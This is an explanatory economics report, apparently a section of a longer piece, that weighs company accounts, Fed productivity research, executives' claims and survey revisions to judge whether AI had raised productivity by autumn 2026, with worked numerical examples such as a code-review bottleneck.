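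The two accounts also imply different share price movements. If Ma is right, a layoff harms the company that announces it, and that company's shares should fall once investors recognise the harm. If the model is right, the company's shares should rise and its competitors' should fall slightly. An event study could include the competitors, but the loss would be spread over so many firms that it might be too small to detect. Competitors' shares might also fall simply because a rival with lower costs can undercut them.

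## Whether gains were visible in company accounts and national statistics by autumn 2026

Company accounts and national statistics record what firms sold and produced, whereas executive surveys and share prices depend on opinion. By October 2026, the accounts and statistics covered nearly four years since ChatGPT appeared. Most economists who examined them that autumn found that AI had little effect on productivity outside a few industries, but they disagreed about whether larger gains were coming.

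### The accounts of large companies

On 24 October 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote that AI had "delivered zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he based this on a comparison of seven technology giants with the other 493 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large listed American companies. Both inflation-adjusted revenue per worker and profit margins (the share of revenue that a company keeps as profit) were rising at the seven and flat at the rest.

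The comparison is good for detecting a large, widespread gain. If AI had raised revenue per worker by 10% at most of the 493 companies, the rise would probably be visible without relying on finance directors' guesses.

It is much worse at detecting a small gain. Suppose the 493 companies take in an average of $500,000 per worker. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, the survey of finance chiefs, executives' answers implied a gain of 0.6% for 2025, which would be $3,000 per worker. A one-percentage-point error in the inflation adjustment would shift the figure by $5,000 per worker. The average could also hide large gains at a few companies. If 50 of them gained 5% and the others nothing, the average would rise by only about 0.5%. Slok's figures are therefore compatible with the small gains executives reported, and "zero" is a stronger claim than the evidence allows.

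The accounts also don't show what would have happened without AI. If weak demand lowered revenue per worker by 2% while AI raised it by 2%, the figure would barely change. The rise at the seven technology companies is ambiguous too, because some of them sell AI or the chips it runs on. A chipmaker's revenue per worker would rise sharply in an AI boom even if none of its own staff used AI.

Slok also argues that ordinary companies now treat spending on tokens, the units of text by which AI developers charge, as a cost that weighs on margins. The amounts look too small to do that at a typical company. The median large firm in the survey of finance chiefs planned to spend $258 per employee on AI in 2026, or about 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $500,000 per worker. Even $2,000 per employee would be only 0.4% of revenue. If a company spent that much and its margin stayed flat, other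 gains must have offset the cost, and AI could have produced them.

Slok says these companies are pulling back from AI, but executives who answered the Atlanta Fed's survey in March reported a clear increase in planned spending (*How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, 2026). They may have changed their minds by October, but the use of AI was still growing. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts the Census Bureau's figures up to 22 October. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 40.7% had used AI in some business function in the previous two weeks, compared with 23.8% of firms with 20 to 49 employees, and both shares had risen steadily since February. Slok could still be right about the budgets, because spending can fall while use grows if tokens get cheaper.

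Low adoption may also explain the flat accounts, since more than half of even the largest firms in the Census figures reported no recent use of AI.

### Growth from the boom itself

Two days after Slok's note, Jan Hatzius, chief economist of the investment bank Goldman Sachs, wrote that the AI boom's contribution to economic growth would peak in late 2026 or early 2027. This contribution is separate from any productivity gain among the companies that use AI. A data centre adds to gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, while it is being built, whether or not its software later helps anyone. Shareholders who feel richer also spend more, and according to Lichtenberg, Goldman estimates that this added 0.4 percentage points to the growth of American consumer spending over the past year, or 0.25% of GDP.

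Hatzius and Slok disagree mainly about the future. Goldman expects the investment to raise productivity and profits eventually, partly by disrupting the labour market, which would hurt the economy at first. Slok doubts that ordinary companies can turn cheap AI into revenue, because in business "intelligence is mostly judgment".

Goldman has some evidence that the disruption has begun. Outside manufacturing, American industries where more firms use AI have had slower employment growth and higher unemployment, as one would expect if AI were replacing workers. But office industries are among the heaviest users of AI, and office employment began to shrink before AI could do much office work, so the same pattern could appear even if AI caused none of it. It would help to know whether each industry's job growth slowed more after it adopted AI than before.

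Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) similarly reports that output per worker is climbing fast in a few American industries that use AI heavily, while their payrolls shrink. AI could explain both, but ordinary cost cutting would produce the same pattern for a while. The article also cites Goldman research suggesting that wider job losses tend not to come until a recession. If so, the calm labour market of 2026 is a poor guide to how many jobs AI will eventually replace.

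### National productivity figures

Across the US economy, output per hour has been rising quickly. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) covers Federal Reserve research into the causes. Much of the improvement comes from increased investment and heavier use of equipment and labour.

Leaving aside changes in workers' skills, economists divide the growth into three parts:

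growth in output per hour = contribution of capital + change in utilisation + growth in adjusted total factor productivity

Utilisation is how intensively firms use the people and machines they already have. A cook might make 20 meals an hour on a quiet night and 30 on a busy one without having learned to cook faster. If output per hour grows by 3% in a year, and new equipment accounts for one percentage point and busier staff for another, only the remaining percentage point could come from better ways of working, including AI.

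Slok uses the San Francisco Fed's estimate of that last part and finds no acceleration since AI arrived. This is better evidence than the headline growth rate, but economists cannot directly observe how hard people work. They infer it from signs such as hours worked per person, and any error in that inference carries over into the estimate.

Contrasting investment with AI is also misleading, because much recent investment is in AI. Data centres and chips count as capital, so they can raise output per hour through the first term of the formula. AI developers' sales also count as output. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that these companies now produce a noticeable fraction of the American software industry's output. National productivity could therefore rise because a few companies sell a great deal of AI, even if their customers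 gain little from it.

Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board conclude that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far. They think the recent pickup probably reflects factors that were already present before generative AI spread, so AI is unlikely to have started it. Their analysis is weaker evidence about what has kept productivity growing since, and they completed most of it in June 2026.

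National figures may not show for years whether AI has raised productivity. If productivity growth typically strays from its trend by one percentage point a year, distinguishing an extra 0.2 points a year from chance would take about a century of data. An extra 0.6 points would take about 11 years. An extra two points would be visible almost at once, so a very large gain is much easier to rule out than a modest one.

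### Remote work and downsizing

In his Fortune essay, Ma attributes the rise in productivity since 2021 more to remote work or downsizing than to AI, but he cites no study for this. The closest source in his own work is his earlier research with Ding on return-to-office mandates, which concerned the performance of individual companies. An office mandate that fails to help a company does not show that remote work raised productivity across the country.

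The Fed economists also doubt that AI explains the pickup, which supports half of Ma's claim, but their findings do not show that remote work explains it. Remote work could have helped, for example by giving firms a wider choice of people to hire. But the main shift happened in 2020, and it could explain several years of fast growth only if its benefits kept spreading throughout those years. If working from home made the economy 2% more productive by 2022, that gain would add nothing to growth in 2026, although output would remain 2% higher.

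Downsizing can raise a company's productivity without raising the country's. A company that dismisses its least productive staff raises its own average, but those people usually find other work. If someone leaves an office job that produces $80 of output an hour for a restaurant job that produces $40, the old employer's productivity may rise while the national figure falls slightly. Downsizing fits the national data better if the remaining staff take on the work of those who left, because this would count as heavier use of labour, one of the causes in the Fed research. These gains may not last, since exhausted people eventually slow down or leave.

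### What technology executives told the Fed

On 16 November, technology executives made the optimistic case to Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chairman, describing their results at the San Francisco Fed. *How tech leaders could shape the Fed's thinking on AI* (Brown, 2026) reports the most striking claims.

Max Levchin, who runs the lending company Affirm, said AI had made its engineers five times more productive and cut the cost of developing new features by 80%. These are the same claim, because if an engineer builds five features in the time one used to take, each costs a fifth as much. A gain that large ought to appear in the accounts. If developing features made up 20% of a company's costs and it built the same number as before, total costs would fall by 16%. If it built five times as many, its costs would not fall, and the benefit would depend on whether customers paid for the extra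 features.

Patrick Collison, the head of the payments company Stripe, said the number of new businesses launching on its platform each week had doubled in a year. Slok's comparison misses startups because the S&P 500 contains only large listed companies. Brown adds that startups are more willing than established firms to let AI develop products and fix bugs on its own. Still, many new businesses stay tiny or fail, so a doubling in launches might add very little to national output.

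Outside the technology industry, Erik Wexler, who runs the non-profit health system Providence, said that software for transcribing appointments saves some doctors two to four hours of paperwork a day. This raises productivity, measured as revenue per worker, if the doctors use the time to see more patients, but not if they go home earlier.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who co-leads Warsh's task force on jobs and productivity, told the same meeting that both utopians and doomers would be disappointed. He expects regulation and weak competition to keep AI from transforming health care, education and housing. That would limit the national gain, because if industries that make up a fifth of the economy become 10% more productive and the rest do not improve, national productivity rises by only 2%. The case of the Providence doctors suggests that individual tasks can change quickly even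 in a heavily regulated industry, but writing notes faster does not by itself make hospital care cheaper.

### Why faster work can fail to reach the accounts

The gains among Levchin's engineers and Slok's flat averages could both be real if most companies have bought AI tools without changing the work around them. Peck (2026), in *Companies still don't quite know what to do with AI*, found that executives and consultants often complain about this. One human-resources executive had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear record of what the money had bought. Brian Elliott, a workplace consultant, said that individuals report being more productive but their companies see hardly any results. Some firms hold back for legal reasons. Banks, for instance, worry about who would be liable if an AI agent used a customer's account to buy something the customer didn't want.

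Several of the people Peck quotes earn their living by helping companies reorganise, so they have an interest in this diagnosis. Software engineering provides independent evidence for it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms using 300 million records of work, including calendar entries and code changes. The firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, so the two economists could compare changes at firms that had just adopted them with changes at firms that had not yet. This comparison largely removes the effect of lasting differences between good and bad employers, which are a serious problem for Ma's correlations.

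The tools made coding more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise as much. Code review was the obstacle with AI agents. Engineers check one another's work before using it, and these reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision.

A hypothetical team writes 20 changes to its software each week and has time to review 22. If AI raises the number it writes to 30, a gain of 50%, its output rises by only 10% because it can still review only 22. If each review also takes 10% longer because the code is harder to check, the team completes 20 changes a week, the same as before. To get more out of the tools, it would have to move people from writing to reviewing.

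This bottleneck is a serious alternative to Ma's explanation, because it would appear even if every engineer loved AI and felt secure. Fear could also make it worse, since engineers who are worried about their jobs may not admit that they have spare time for reviewing. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, comes close to Ma's view in its stock market listing filing, which according to Peck names "the natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to the company's growth. But that resistance may come as much from managers and legal departments as from frightened staff.

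Some companies that did reorganise reported better results. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists conducted 66 interviews at 58 businesses that use Claude. The most valuable uses often involved rearranging roles and workplaces around AI. The interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring. Anthropic was interviewing its own customers, and people who had reorganised a department would want to believe it was worthwhile, so the interviews are better evidence of how companies use AI than of how much they gain.

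### How quickly the survey aged

The survey behind the 90% figure covered three years, much of which came before the gains that Levchin and Collison were describing. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of the mostly software-related tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months.

A three-year average also hides recent change. If AI added nothing to a firm's productivity in the first two years and 0.6% in the third, the average gain is 0.2% a year.

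In May the Atlanta Fed researchers wrote that they would soon update the survey with help from more central banks. A revision was out by late October. Its main results, as given by Orrell (2026) in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, a newsletter on AI and work, appear here beside the earlier ones. The conversions between yearly and three-year figures are approximate.

| | March version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
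| Firms using AI | 69% | 78% |
| Effect on productivity, past three years | +0.29%, or 0.1 points a year | 0.2 points a year, or +0.6% |
| Forecast for productivity, next three years | +1.4%, or 0.5 points a year | 0.6 points a year, or +1.8% |
| Firms expecting AI to change their employment | 37% | over 40% |

The estimated gain so far has roughly doubled, and rounding cannot explain the whole increase. If the additional central banks took part, some of the increase may come from adding countries where executives are more enthusiastic. Comparing the same firms in both rounds would be the best check. The new total of 0.6% over three years equals the gain that the finance chiefs' answers implied for 2025 alone. The two surveys would agree if nearly all of the gain came in the last year, although they cover different countries and firms.

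Executives still reported almost no net effect on employment. Orrell gives averages but not the share of firms that saw no gain, so the 90% figure can't be updated from the revision. The average could double because many more firms reported small gains or because a few reported large ones, and only the first case would make the Fortune headline out of date.

Even a doubled gain is small compared with the growth in what the models can do. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, expects the productivity data to catch up within five to eight years, rather than the 15 that computers took. Messer founded an AI company and so has an incentive to be optimistic, but the forecast is specific enough to check. Counting from the release of ChatGPT, the gains should be clear in the national figures between late 2027 and late 2030.
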